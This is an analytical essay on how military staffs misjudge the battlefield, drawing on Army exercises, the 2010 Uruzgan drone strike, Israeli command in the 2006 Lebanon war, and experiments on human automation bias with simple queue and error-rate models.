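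The 2024 exercises show in more detail how the picture of enemy forces goes wrong. After a strike, the staff has to estimate what the strike destroyed, a task the Army calls battle damage assessment. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, units often relied on a single image or video of wrecked equipment. Headquarters formed assessment teams just before the exercise, and the working groups meant to compare results rarely met. Some staffs overestimated the damage and others underestimated it. The centre also warned that staffs can count the same strike twice when they work with outside units, such as the air force.

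Double counting does more harm the longer it continues. Suppose an enemy force starts with *N* tanks and loses *k* a day, and the staff counts a fraction *d* of these losses twice. After *t* days the true number left is *N* − *kt*, but the staff believes it is

$$N - k(1+d)t.$$

If a force starts with 90 tanks and loses ten a day, and the staff counts three in ten losses twice, the staff will believe after three days that 51 tanks are left when there are 60. That estimate is 15 percent too low, an error a commander might be able to tolerate. After six days the staff will believe 12 are left when there are 30, which is 60 percent too low. The rate of double counting hasn't changed, but the extra losses have added up while the number of remaining tanks has fallen.

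Missed losses make the estimate too high instead. A staff that overlooks three losses in ten would believe on the sixth day that it faced 48 tanks when it faced 30, and might waste ammunition on wrecks or delay an attack it could have won. The centre described how such errors carry over from one day's targeting plan to the next, until the division has departed from its plan and used up supplies it was counting on.

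A commander who attacks because the map shows 12 tanks isn't necessarily overrelying on it by the first section's test, since the commander may never learn what the number was based on. The case for overreliance is stronger against a staff that knew each sighting came from a single video and had time to ask for a second source.

Some gaps in the shared picture come from how headquarters divide the ground. A line on the map separates the area a division watches from the area its corps watches. Staffs drew these lines in their first orders but rarely moved them as the battle moved, so the two headquarters could both search one valley while neither searched the next. A valley that looked empty on the shared map might then be one that neither was watching, because each believed the other was covering it.

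### Newer command software

When Bolton wrote, the Army was moving from Command Post of the Future, which he considered slow, cluttered and hard to learn, to Command Post Computing Environment, which gathers several separate programs into one web-based display. One of his survey respondents described an exercise in which two corps used different systems. According to the respondent, the corps commander whose staff was training on the older system had stopped looking at it by the end.

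DefenseScoop reported that DOT&E found the first version of the newer system effective at improving the situation awareness of commanders and staffs, but with problems in reliability, training and usability. This verdict is more favourable than Bolton's on the older system, and it comes from a body whose job is to find faults. But a staff whose awareness has improved can still be badly wrong about part of the situation.

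The 2024 exercises introduced another program, the Army Intelligence Data Platform, which is meant to become the main intelligence system. It arrived so quickly that units had no written procedures for using it in the field and fell back on habits from older software. Nobody had fully tested whether it exchanged data with Command Post Computing Environment or with the system that directs artillery. If an enemy battery appears on the intelligence screen but not on the artillery's, the intelligence section may assume that the gunners are dealing with it.

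Many staffs relied instead on a cloud service to build their shared maps. The Center for Army Lessons Learned considered the service good for combining reports, but not enough on its own for gathering, analysing and distributing information about the enemy. The centre also found that the maps and the staff's running estimates held an overwhelming amount of data. It advised staffs to build both around the information the commander needed for specific decisions.

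The centre's job is to find things to fix, so its report is likely to dwell on failures. It also gives few figures, and words like "often" and "rarely" don't show whether a staff misjudged the enemy's strength by five percent or by half. The trainers could measure this fairly easily, because the computer that simulates the battle already holds the enemy's true strength. Each morning they could ask the intelligence, operations, artillery and supply sections separately how many enemy tanks were left and what the division was about to do. If the sections gave the same wrong number of tanks, the trainers would know to look at how the staff counts its strikes. If the supply section named the wrong river crossing, they would know that the commander's latest guidance hadn't reached it.

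## Sorting too much information under time pressure

A supply section that keeps sending fuel south may never have received the commander's new guidance. Or the guidance may have arrived among several hundred messages that morning, and the section didn't open it in time. The second failure is harder to fix with a better network because the message was delivered.

### How a command post falls behind

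In *Data Overload in an Age of Transformation*, Pawlak (2025) describes serving in the 101st Airborne Division as a battle captain, the person who coordinates the information that flows into and out of a command post. His staff received reports in one chat room, sent out guidance in another, and entered information for briefings in a separate slide deck, spreadsheet or map. In one exercise a single radio operator had to watch more than 20 chat rooms. Each section also added its own layers and folders to the shared map in Maven, until the staff had trouble finding or revising anything on it.

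The staff often responded to the confusion by opening more chat rooms, each containing information the others lacked. They also joined subordinate units' rooms and questioned the officers there directly. Those officers spent their time answering when they were supposed to be planning the next 24 hours, so the division got more messages and less analysis. This is one officer's account, and he accepts that yearly staff turnover may explain some of the trouble.

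A simple queue shows how a staff can cope well and then quickly fall behind. Suppose a cell can assess *μ* messages an hour and *λ* arrive. The average time from a message's arrival until the cell has finished with it is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

When a cell that can assess 60 messages an hour receives 50 an hour, it finishes each one an average of 6 minutes after it arrives. At 58 an hour, the average is 30 minutes, so a 16 percent increase in messages makes the delay five times as long. Messages come in bunches and some take much longer than others to assess, so the cell needs quiet spells to catch up, and it has hardly any at 58 messages an hour.

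The formula assumes that messages arrive randomly and independently, that assessment times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, that the whole cell works through one queue, and that nobody gives up on a message. It also gives a long-run average, so a cell that began with an empty queue would need days at 58 messages an hour to get close to the 30-minute figure.

A short rush of messages can create a backlog that takes hours to clear. If 90 messages arrive in one hour and the cell can process only about 60, about 30 are left over. When arrivals fall back to 50 an hour, the cell clears only ten of the backlog each hour and needs three hours to catch up.

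Copying messages between chat rooms makes this worse. If 50 messages arrive and people paste eight of them into a second room, a cell that assesses every copy must assess 58. Its average delay rises from 6 minutes to 30, though the copies add no new information. Readers can also mistake the copies for confirmation. The website Public Intelligence cites a 2003 article about the invasion of Iraq, describing how news of a single radio intercept about poisonous artillery shells spread quickly through military chat by copy and paste.

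### What researchers saw in the Army's network exercises

Between 2013 and 2017, a team led by the US Army Research Laboratory studied this problem at the Network Integration Evaluations, brigade-level exercises that the Army held twice a year to develop its battlefield networks. *The New Equipment is Here, Now Comes the Hard Part* (Hawley and Swehla, 2018) describes the results. The researchers observed command posts at work, interviewed commanders and staff, and reviewed the exercise database. The paper gives no message counts or error rates, and the study had no comparison group, so it shows what people struggled with but not how many decisions were worse as a result.

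People complained most about "information overload" when the fighting was fast or the enemy had surprised them. Company commanders seemed to be the most affected, because they received a great deal of information and had to keep higher headquarters informed without a formal staff to help. "Sometimes, I don't know what I'm missing," one said.

In battalions and brigades, the battle captain was mainly responsible for sorting the information. One captain in an artillery battalion counted 13 sources that he had to combine. He didn't know the strengths and weaknesses of each, so he relied on the operators to explain them when there was time. He had received no training for the job. Another battle captain was a second lieutenant with less than a year in the Army.

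Hawley and Swehla separate the load that comes with a complex job from the load that poor design and training add. They thought most of this added load probably came from people not knowing how to use the systems, alone or as a team. Most of the staff they asked had received no formal training on their main workstation. Some systems also couldn't share maps with each other.

These faults lengthen the queue by slowing the staff down. In the formula, the average delay depends only on the gap between *μ* and *λ*. If clumsy software cuts the cell's capacity from 60 messages an hour to 52, the average delay with 50 arrivals an hour is again 30 minutes. A commander who hears complaints of overload may therefore reduce delays as much by training the staff as by cutting the number of messages.

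One general said he could grasp the situation from a well-arranged paper board in under 30 seconds, but not as readily from the digital displays. Paper maps, once banned from the exercises, were everywhere by the end. The researchers couldn't tell whether the displays had a built-in limit or the staff weren't used to them, so it was unclear how much difference better training would make.

### What an overloaded staff does

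People who can't assess everything have to drop something. Trainers who watch a staff in an exercise can look for four responses:

| Response | What an observer can look for |
|---|---|
| Skipping messages | A growing gap between a message's arrival and its first opening, and messages that nobody opens |
| Filtering by source | The staff act on a report from one sender and ignore the same report from another |
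| Deferring to the display | Officers quote the map and make fewer radio calls to check it |
| No longer seeking contrary evidence | Questions ask only for more support, and nobody follows up a report that doesn't fit |

Overload can contribute to automation bias by leading people to defer to the display, but either problem can occur without the other. A staff working with paper maps and too many radios can be overloaded with no software to trust, while an officer can trust a single screen too much even on a quiet night.

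Suppose a watch officer has ten minutes before an artillery strike, and his map shows 20 icons near the target. Checking one by radio takes two minutes, so he can check only five. Relying on the map for the other 15 is not excessive by the first section's test, because he couldn't have gotten better information in time.

Trainers could tell overload from automation bias by rerunning a scenario at half the message rate with a different but equally good staff. If the second staff catch the map's errors, the first staff's problem was probably overload. If the second staff read the contrary reports and still follow the map, more time alone won't fix the problem.

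### Uruzgan, 2010: how the children became "one adolescent"

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports that up to 23 Afghans were killed and 12 injured. The commander of a US special forces team searching the village of Khod had mistaken the civilians for insurgents trying to outflank him.

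Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the morning from the transcripts and testimony of the military inquiry led by Major General Timothy McHale. A Predator drone crew in Nevada was filming the convoy, while video analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same pictures and typed what they saw into a chat room. The screeners had no direct link to the troops. The drone's pilot chose what to pass on by radio to an air controller with the ground commander.

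At 5:34 a.m. the screeners reported a possible weapon, and the pilot passed this on almost at once. At 5:36 they reported at least one child, and at 5:38 they reported two. The crew objected. The sensor operator, who aimed the camera, didn't believe children would be out at that hour, and the pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to call children but not rifles. He then told the controller that there were two "possible children". The screeners' messages had not included the word "possible", if the copy McHale's team used is accurate. At 5:41, after seeing what looked like a scuffle, the pilot reported a "potential use of human shields".

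About two hours later, the pilot told the controller that the screeners had counted 21 "military-age males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. Without consulting the screeners, the sensor operator guessed about 12 years old, and the pilot said "early teens". The screeners then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

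Mention of the children dropped out of the reports in stages. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reported that McHale found the crew had led the ground commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The radio record shows that the commander's controller heard about possible children at least twice, but the wording made their presence sound less certain and then made them sound older. The Dead Wild Roses blog post *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), a weak source, quotes an account in which the helicopter crews heard of 21 military-age males and at least three weapons, but no children or adolescents.

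At about 7:10 the screeners concluded that the convoy was leaving the area, and told the crew that it was too far away to be outflanking anyone. The crew never passed this on. The ground commander had other reasons to expect an attack. He had intercepted radio talk about fighters gathering, and his outposts reported women and children leaving nearby villages. He thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. One of McHale's investigators put them about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the Americans first saw them and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters struck. A helicopter pilot estimated that the drive back would take about three hours.

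Officers at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar knew the convoy was moving away. After 8 a.m. their legal adviser asked for the distance, which a sergeant measured as 12.8 kilometres. The adviser told them there were no grounds for a strike, so they arranged for other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The ground commander didn't know about this plan. To reach him, headquarters had to send a chat message to the drone crew in Nevada. The crew would then radio his controller, who would ask him to turn on his satellite phone. He testified that he had reported his decision to strike between 8:20 and 8:30, but McHale's team couldn't confirm it because the record of his reports stopped at 6:50.

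### Overload or expectation?

Air Force and Army officials later named information overload as an underlying cause. *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reports that the crew had to watch the video while taking part in dozens of message and radio exchanges. This heavy load may have left the crew less patient with the screeners.

But overload doesn't explain well what happened to the children. An overloaded crew usually misses messages or reads them late, whereas this crew read the screeners' messages within minutes and disputed them. They treated signs of danger and signs of innocence differently. When they saw no weapons, they supposed that the men had hidden them, and when the passengers stopped to pray, the sensor operator considered it typical of the Taliban.

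The crew also had time to question whether the convoy was hostile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), Americans tracked it for more than four hours. From about 7:30, the vehicles stood still for half an hour or more while the passengers made repairs, and the crew spent part of that time planning how to pursue survivors. McHale concluded that the drone personnel had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force, which also fits an explanation based on their expectations better than one based on information overload.

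Inexperience explains the night battle captain's inaction in Kandahar better than the number of messages does. He usually monitored eight to ten operations at once, but that night one operation mattered most, and he had it on a giant screen. He had been in the job for three weeks with little training. He made no log entries for about two hours, and he told McHale that he hadn't thought it necessary to wake anyone.

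In *Compliance Trap*, Holder (2022) uses the strike to argue that a focus on obeying the law of war is detached from how forces "achieve" compliance in practice. Some of the crew's talk supports this. The sensor operator said that if the men opened fire first, it would put "any possible civilian casualties on the enemy". He was treating the children's presence partly as a question of who would be to blame. Holder's explanation is compatible with the explanation that the crew expected an enemy, and neither depends on overload.

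The strike is also a poor example of automation bias, because people labeled what the drone's video showed. Colonel Gus Benton, who pressed Kandahar for a strike, relied too little on the display. He admitted that he had missed an icon in the corner of the video that showed which way the convoy was moving.

### Remedies and what they can hide

Some company commanders at the network exercises had their second-in-command watch the computers and pass on only what mattered, an arrangement called the "Digital XO". This freed them to command, though Hawley and Swehla note that nobody had rigorously evaluated it and that it probably takes extra coordination. It also means the commander sees only what one other person considers important. The Predator pilot filled a similar role over Uruzgan and did not pass on the screeners' judgement that the convoy was leaving.

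A direct link to the troops can bypass such a filter. *Military Intelligence Taps Social Networking Skills* (Drew, 2010) describes another team of analysts in the Afghan war who used chat rooms to warn Marines about roadside bombs. While Marines were lining up an air strike, the analysts sent "2 poss children in fov" (two possible children in the camera's field of view). But if every analyst can write to every unit, each unit has more messages to sort.

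Pawlak recommends a fixed reporting matrix that sets out in advance what units must report. Such rules can also set priorities. Suppose ten of the 58 messages an hour count as urgent and the cell always takes those next. Under the queue's other assumptions, the urgent messages take about 2 minutes on average and the other 48 take about 36. This is a large gain if the sender can recognise what is urgent, but a vital message wrongly marked "routine" waits longer than it would have without the rule.

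A threshold can also hide a pattern. If units must report only groups of ten or more vehicles, they will not report four groups of three in neighbouring valleys. A threshold also depends on somebody applying it. Kandahar had criteria for waking senior officers, and the director of its operations centre later said that the situation had met them, but he had slept through it.

Technology can reduce how much video people have to watch. *Military Deluged in Intelligence From Drones*, a news report from the month before the strike, describes an Air Force plan to add 2,500 analysts and a $500 million computer system that could automatically send alerts with video highlights. Highlights save time by omitting footage, so a clip of the man with a possible rifle at 5:34 might have ended before the screeners saw a child at 5:36. An officer who receives only the clip has no reason to suspect that anything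 is missing, so the clip should at least link to the full video and note any disagreement among the analysts.

Standard vocabulary is an easier way to save time, but a short label can imply a conclusion. The term "military-age male" made a man sound like a fighter but gave the ground commander almost no information about what the man was doing. It was also no quicker to type than "adult male." McHale recommended banning the term. Senior special forces officers objected, but General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, agreed with McHale.

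## Deciding whether to command from the screen or from the front

Before the Uruzgan strike, the headquarters in Kandahar and the commander on the ground each lacked information that the other had. A commander choosing between a rear headquarters and a position with the troops faces a similar problem, because in either place they will miss things that are obvious from the other. Israelis argued bitterly over this choice after their 2006 war in Lebanon, when critics accused officers of hiding behind plasma screens.

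### What each position hides

A brigade commander in a rear headquarters has drone video, a digital map, most of his staff, and good radio links to the artillery and neighbouring units. He can see that one battalion has stopped and send another around it, but he may not find out why it stopped. A reservist who fought in Lebanon said his unit slowed down because 25 soldiers collapsed from dehydration, but a map would show only that the unit was behind schedule.

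A commander who goes forward can see the ground, judge how tired his soldiers are and check that a subordinate has understood an order. But if he has three battalions and trouble is equally likely in each, he will be with the wrong one two times out of three. He will then have to follow the crisis by radio, with only a few of his staff beside him. He may also be wounded or killed; late in the Lebanon war, a single ambush wounded both the commander of a tank battalion and his deputy.

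The balance between commanding from the screen and from the front depends on how large a force the commander leads. A battalion commander whose companies are all in one village can see much of the battle in person, but a chief of staff cannot see a whole war that way. The picture at headquarters also depends on feeds that can fail, as Israel's border sensors did on 7 October 2023.

In the West Bank, Israel's army had good reasons to keep brigade commanders back. Kaplinsky (2017), who helped to make this policy and was deputy chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) in 2006, describes it in *The IDF in the Years before the Second Lebanon War*. Raids on Palestinian militants were small and carefully prepared, and if bad weather interfered with the intelligence, the army could usually wait a day. In November 2002 gunmen killed Colonel Dror Weinberg, who commanded the Hebron Brigade,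 when he went out to look for the cell behind a shooting. Kaplinsky cites the debate over Weinberg's death in defence of keeping commanders in the rear. He concedes that this may have created the "plasma commanders" of 2006, though he thinks the label is unfair to the officers who followed the policy in the West Bank.

### Who stayed behind in Lebanon

The war began on 12 July 2006, when Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement, attacked an Israeli border patrol and seized two soldiers. Israel responded with air strikes and then about two weeks of ground raids. According to Frantzman's *The road to redemption*, the war lasted 34 days and killed 121 Israeli soldiers, and Israel launched a large ground offensive only in the last 60 hours.

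The best evidence of where commanders were comes from Division 91, which did much of the fighting under Brigadier General Gal Hirsch. Yoram Yair, a retired general who investigated the division for the Defense Ministry, found that seven of its eight brigade commanders had watched their troops on video screens from the Israeli side of the border, the news agency JTA reported. By another Israeli count, only one of 11 brigade commanders entered Lebanon before the war ended. The two counts probably cover different sets of brigades, but in both, nearly all the commanders stayed in Israel.

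Lieutenant General Dan Halutz, Israel's chief of staff, ran the 2006 Lebanon War from headquarters in Tel Aviv. Ynetnews' *IDF war probe* reported that Udi Shani, a reserve general who led an internal inquiry, thought Halutz had spent too little time at the front and had ignored dissent among his top commanders.

Little is publicly known about what any commander's screen showed at a given moment. Aerial video can show vehicles and people in the open, but not the bunkers and tunnels Hezbollah had spent six years building. A brigade commander on the next hill could not have seen the tunnels either. One special forces soldier said intelligence had led his unit to expect "a tent and three Kalashnikovs", but they found a steel door leading to a network of tunnels.

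Yair's main complaint was about the soldiers, who he found had a harder time understanding their situation and carrying out their missions when their commanders were absent. Even a perfect video feed would not have solved that problem, because it shows the commander what his troops are doing but doesn't let them know what he wants.

### Bint Jbeil and the Saluki valley

Hezbollah's leader had given a victory speech in 2000 in Bint Jbeil, a large town near the border. On 25 July, with Israeli brigades in position around the town, Hirsch told reporters that his forces controlled it. The Jerusalem Post's *Army seals off Hizbullah stronghold of Bint Jbail* reported that the commander of the 7th Armoured Brigade also claimed complete control and said nobody could come in or out without Israeli permission. At 5:30 the next morning, two companies of the Golani Brigade walked into heavy fire from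 Hezbollah fighters, some on the upper floors of buildings. Nine Israeli soldiers died, and evacuating the casualties took all night. The army never fully secured the town.

A ring of friendly icons around a town can look like control of the town, but it doesn't show who is inside. The two officers may have made that mistake, or they may equally have relied on radio reports or wanted to sound confident in front of journalists during a war.

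The decision to attack is even harder to blame on a screen. Halutz thought that capturing the town would create a "spectacle of victory", and he reportedly told Udi Adam, the head of Northern Command, to take it with one battalion. Adam objected that the old quarter alone had more than 5,000 houses. That is about ten houses for each soldier in a battalion of 500. A visit to the front might have made the point more vividly, but Halutz had already heard it from Adam and overruled him.

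Troops at the front can also give a false picture. On 12 August infantry from another division reported that they had secured the high ground above the Saluki valley. They had probably occupied several buildings and cleared little else. When 24 tanks started to cross the valley, Hezbollah missiles hit 11 of them, and 12 soldiers died in the battle. A commander might have discovered the mistake by going up to look, or by asking from the rear which buildings the infantry had searched.

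The clearest evidence of an inaccurate picture at the top comes from the Winograd Commission (2008), which the government appointed to investigate the war. The commission's final report covers the battle for Bint Jbeil, since its interim report stopped after the first six days of fighting. Stoil's *Winograd IDF plans were anything but best laid* describes the commission's finding that the General Staff was not fully aware of what its forces were doing in the field. The General Staff also gave inconsistent orders to halt. It may have trusted its screens too much, or the reports it needed may have come late or not at all.

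### Rival explanations

Kober (2008), in *The Israel defense forces in the Second Lebanon War*, lists many reasons for the army's poor performance, including years of policing duty, a slow realisation that this was a war, and a belief that an army could control territory without capturing it. Many of these would have hurt the army whether its commanders led from a screen or from the front.

Lack of training is the clearest example. According to Kaplinsky, the army's training budget fell from 1 billion shekels in 2001 to 500 million in 2006. The budget for training reservists fell from about 500 million to 150 million, and was zero in 2003. Some regular units had served in the West Bank for as long as 12 months without a break, and some company commanders had never led a full company before Lebanon. Helmer (2007), in *Not quite counterinsurgency*, quotes a description of the army in those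 years as "like a large SWAT team".

David Johnson, a RAND researcher who studied the war, reached a similar conclusion. *Lessons From Hybrid Wars* (2010) summarises his view that the army had cut training in combined arms, the use of tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft together. The air force had also withdrawn its forward air controllers, who direct air strikes, from the ground brigades. In *Military Capabilities for Hybrid War* (2010), Johnson argues that long-range fire is essential against an enemy like Hezbollah but not enough without heavy ground forces. A brigade commander who had crossed the border would still have lacked air controllers and practice in combined arms.

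Brigadier General Erez Zuckerman, who commanded a reserve armoured division, had spent most of his career as a naval commando and had never trained in the use of tanks. Commanding from the front would not have given him that training. Ynetnews' *Lebanon war commander resigns* reported that he resigned and accepted that he had failed.

Unclear orders are harder to separate from the question of location. The inquiry into Division 91 found that missions were vague and changed too often for units to prepare, according to Ynetnews. Troops left areas they controlled and later had to recapture them. Part of the confusion came from a new doctrine that Halutz had approved in April 2006. It combined American ideas about paralysing an enemy through precise strikes with an Israeli planning method that borrowed terms from French philosophy and architecture. Ron Tira, an air force campaign planner who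 read the division's orders after the war, called them impossible to understand. In an account for The Cove, an Australian Army website, a former operations officer in a reserve brigade also recalls obscure doctrine in orders.

A brigade commander at the front could have explained such an order to his battalions in plain words and checked whether they understood it. That would have helped only if he understood it himself, and investigators found that brigade commanders often did not. *The IDF implementing lessons learned from the Second Lebanon War* (2017) also describes confusion higher up the chain of command. Before the war, the army had made its regional commands responsible for coordinating all the fighting in their areas, which led to tension over who was in charge.

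Politicians and generals also hesitated over what kind of war they wanted. Halutz rejected a prepared plan for a ground invasion in favour of air strikes alone, then agreed to limited raids. According to The Washington Times (2008), the commission found that soldiers and commanders didn't understand why they should risk their lives to raid places they would soon leave. Stoil reported that the generals had given the politicians few options, although the commission held the government ultimately responsible. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Soldiers fought bravely, in cause of a 'mistaken conception'*, the final report placed most of the military blame on the high command and the ground forces, with field commanders operating without clear orders.

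Kaplinsky thinks commanders relied on screens because senior officers, himself included, failed to convince the army that it was now at war and no longer policing the West Bank. He writes that some commanders therefore stayed close to their plasma screens, and that one division commander postponed an operation because of the weather. If he is right, the policing mindset both kept commanders in the rear and made them too cautious, so rear command and excessive caution would have appeared together even if the screens did no harm.

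Comparing the brigades of Division 91 wouldn't show whether commanding from the front works better. Only one of the eight commanders crossed the border, and even if a commander's location made no difference, his brigade would have had a one-in-eight chance of performing best.

### The commanders' replies

Hirsch denies that he hid behind a screen. He told Frantzman that he went to be with his soldiers at the end of each day, and he writes that his command post was under constant fire. On the first day he was sending forces after the kidnappers and returned to his operations centre four hours later. He says the detached officers were those in Tel Aviv, who did not change into battle dress or open the war room. Kaplinsky partly supports him, since he regrets that the army didn't open its supreme command post early in the war. Halutz replied that he had fully backed Hirsch and that Hirsch was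 avoiding responsibility. In 2015 Gadi Eisenkot, a later chief of staff, publicly praised Hirsch and credited him with nine years of quiet in the north. The praise restored some of Hirsch's reputation but did not address where his brigade commanders had been.

Other officers also blamed the level above them. *Eitam to Winograd panel*, by Rettig Gur, reports that Effie Eitam, a politician who had once commanded Division 91, told the commission that senior leaders had failed while everyone from the brigade commanders down fought bravely. His account clears the officers whom Yair criticised for staying behind. A field commander quoted by Dawn called army headquarters out of touch and complained of constant changes, but he too changed his plans hours before sending in his reservists. In *The Second Lebanon War*, an article in the army's Hebrew-language journal, Segal argues that the highest level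 of command is always responsible for a missed opportunity. If that is true by definition, no evidence about a brigade commander's conduct could count against it.

Most of this testimony dates from after a disappointing war, when careers were at stake. A RAND study by Russell Glenn describes the army as chastened and the country as introspective. Witnesses knew how the battles had ended, and failure made a headquarters full of screens look cowardly, though it might have looked modern after a victory. In its English summary, the commission described the facts before it as "extensive, charged and complex". *Hit by Our Own Forces' Fire*, a critical article in Hebrew by Siboni (2008), treats the commissioners' questions to witnesses as evidence of the commissioners' own view of Israel's security.

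Some of the evidence is stronger than the rest. Kaplinsky is more credible than officers who blame only others, because he admits mistakes of his own. The claim to control Bint Jbeil appeared in print during the war, so hindsight could not have altered it. Many soldiers could also confirm where each brigade commander was, though the effect of his absence is a matter of judgement.

### Gaza, 2008–09

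According to *Boots not planes beat hybrid foes* (2009), after the war the army spent heavily on training and equipping its ground forces, shifted that training back to conventional combat, and returned air controllers to ground units. In December 2008 it began a three-week operation against Hamas in Gaza. Kaplinsky, who had led the army's review of the war and watched the operation on television as a civilian, thought it went much better. He credited plans that everyone from the division down to the individual soldier had practised, along with better equipment, fuller stores, and closer cooperation between air and ground forces.

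Kaplinsky doesn't mention where the brigade commanders were. Even if they all went into Gaza with their troops, that would not prove their presence made the difference, because so much else had changed. The army also used its best units, against a different enemy, and he warned that the circumstances were unique.

### Location or reliance on the display?

The evidence from Lebanon better supports the criticism that commanders stayed too far back than the criticism that they trusted their displays too much. Overreliance, in the sense used so far, requires a commander to follow his screen when better evidence contradicts it, and none of the episodes around Bint Jbeil or the Saluki valley clearly shows this. Yair's finding about the soldiers would apply equally to a brigade commander who stayed in Israel with a paper map and a radio.

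The screens may still have contributed by making it seem harmless for a commander to stay away from the front. A commander watching his troops on video may feel that he is already with them, while one with only a radio knows how little he can see.

An exercise could test whether commanders lose touch with their troops because of where they command from or because of live video. Brigade commanders of similar experience would fight the same battle from the rear or from the front, in each case with or without video. Trainers would ask the soldiers what their mission was and ask each commander what condition the soldiers were in. If soldiers under rear commanders understood their mission less well than those under front commanders, whether or not the commanders had video, location would be the cause. To find out whether video keeps commanders away from the front, the trainers would have to run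 the battle again and let the commanders choose where to stand. If those with video went forward less often and knew less about their troops as a result, the video would be part of the cause.

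## Accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendation

It is hard to say whether Israeli commanders trusted their screens too much in 2006, because little is known about what the screens showed. In an experiment, researchers control the screen and know the right answer, so they can count how often people accept bad advice or reject good advice. The results seem to conflict. Students in a flight simulator followed about two-thirds of a computer's wrong instructions, but Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike on a machine's advice than on a human analyst's.

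### Wrong instructions beside accurate gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the flight simulator experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said the map and gauges were always right.

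Out of 100 events, the aid gave the right instruction for 88, a wrong one for six and none for the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 percent) of the six events for which it gave no instruction, while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent) of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65 percent) of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

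This is a clear case of overreliance, because whenever the aid and a gauge disagreed, the gauge was right, and the students could have checked it at a glance. On average, they guessed that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, so people can rely too much on a tool even while underestimating it.

Yet the aid improved the students' overall scores, from an average of 83.7 correct responses out of 100 without it to 88.7 with it. Students with the aid made 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right and 6.2 fewer on the other 12. If each extra mistake on those 12 events had been about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the aid would have had no net benefit. A wrong engine shutdown or artillery strike could easily be that much more harmful.

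Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar trial with pilots in a realistic simulator. Researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of an engine fire. When a false fire message appeared, nearly all of them shut down an engine. Afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. People may therefore not respond to a machine's advice in the way they say they would.

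Operators can misremember the evidence they saw. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, some pilots wrongly remembered seeing cues they would have expected to accompany the event the computer reported. An operator may therefore tell an investigator, honestly but wrongly, that other evidence supported the computer.

Skitka also tested several remedies. She had 144 students use the same kind of aid, either alone or in pairs. A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, although this "co-pilot" was also busy with multiplication problems. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor telling students that they must check helped. Teaching students about errors of commission and omission did reduce errors of commission. Students who had this lesson followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training.

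The lesson did not reduce errors of omission, possibly because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check. When the aid gives no instruction, the person has to remember to look at the gauges.

### Why rare errors can be harder to catch

Suppose an aid is wrong in a share *e* of cases and its operator catches a share *c* of those errors. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and get past the operator is

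$$e(1-c).$$

A more accurate aid can produce worse results if its operator becomes less careful. If an aid is wrong 10 percent of the time and a careful operator catches 80 percent of its errors, 2 percent of its recommendations are wrong and go uncaught. If an upgrade then halves the error rate to 5 percent, but the operator relaxes and catches only half the errors, that figure rises to 2.5 percent.

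An upgrade won't always increase the number of uncaught errors. If the upgrade had cut the error rate to 1 percent, no more than 1 percent could get through, even if the operator stopped checking altogether. But each remaining error may become more dangerous as the aid improves, because the operator is less likely to catch it. Whether the total number of uncaught errors rises depends on how much less the operator checks.

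Operators have some good reasons to check an aid less when it is more accurate. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches any error. An officer would spend an average of ten minutes checking for each error found if the aid is wrong one time in ten, and almost 17 hours if it is wrong one time in 1,000. Most staffs couldn't justify 17 hours to catch a misrouted fuel truck, but they might to avoid bombing the wrong house. A sensible rule would therefore base the amount of checking on both the aid's accuracy and the harm a mistake would do.

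An officer with a more accurate aid gets less practice at recognising its errors. At 50 recommendations a day, an aid that is wrong one time in 1,000 makes a mistake about once every 20 days. An officer on a short posting might see only a few such mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. They cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But the aids differed in consistency as well as in overall accuracy. Periods of low accuracy may keep people alert because they see the aid fail, so the comparison doesn't show that a steady 99 percent accuracy produces more bias than a steady 95 percent.

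### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

Most early studies of automation bias were small and did not involve war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

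People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

That curve is least certain at the expert end. Kahn and colleagues report that only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's questions about AI correctly, so a high "background" score depended mostly on people's own accounts of what they had heard about AI and which applications they had used.

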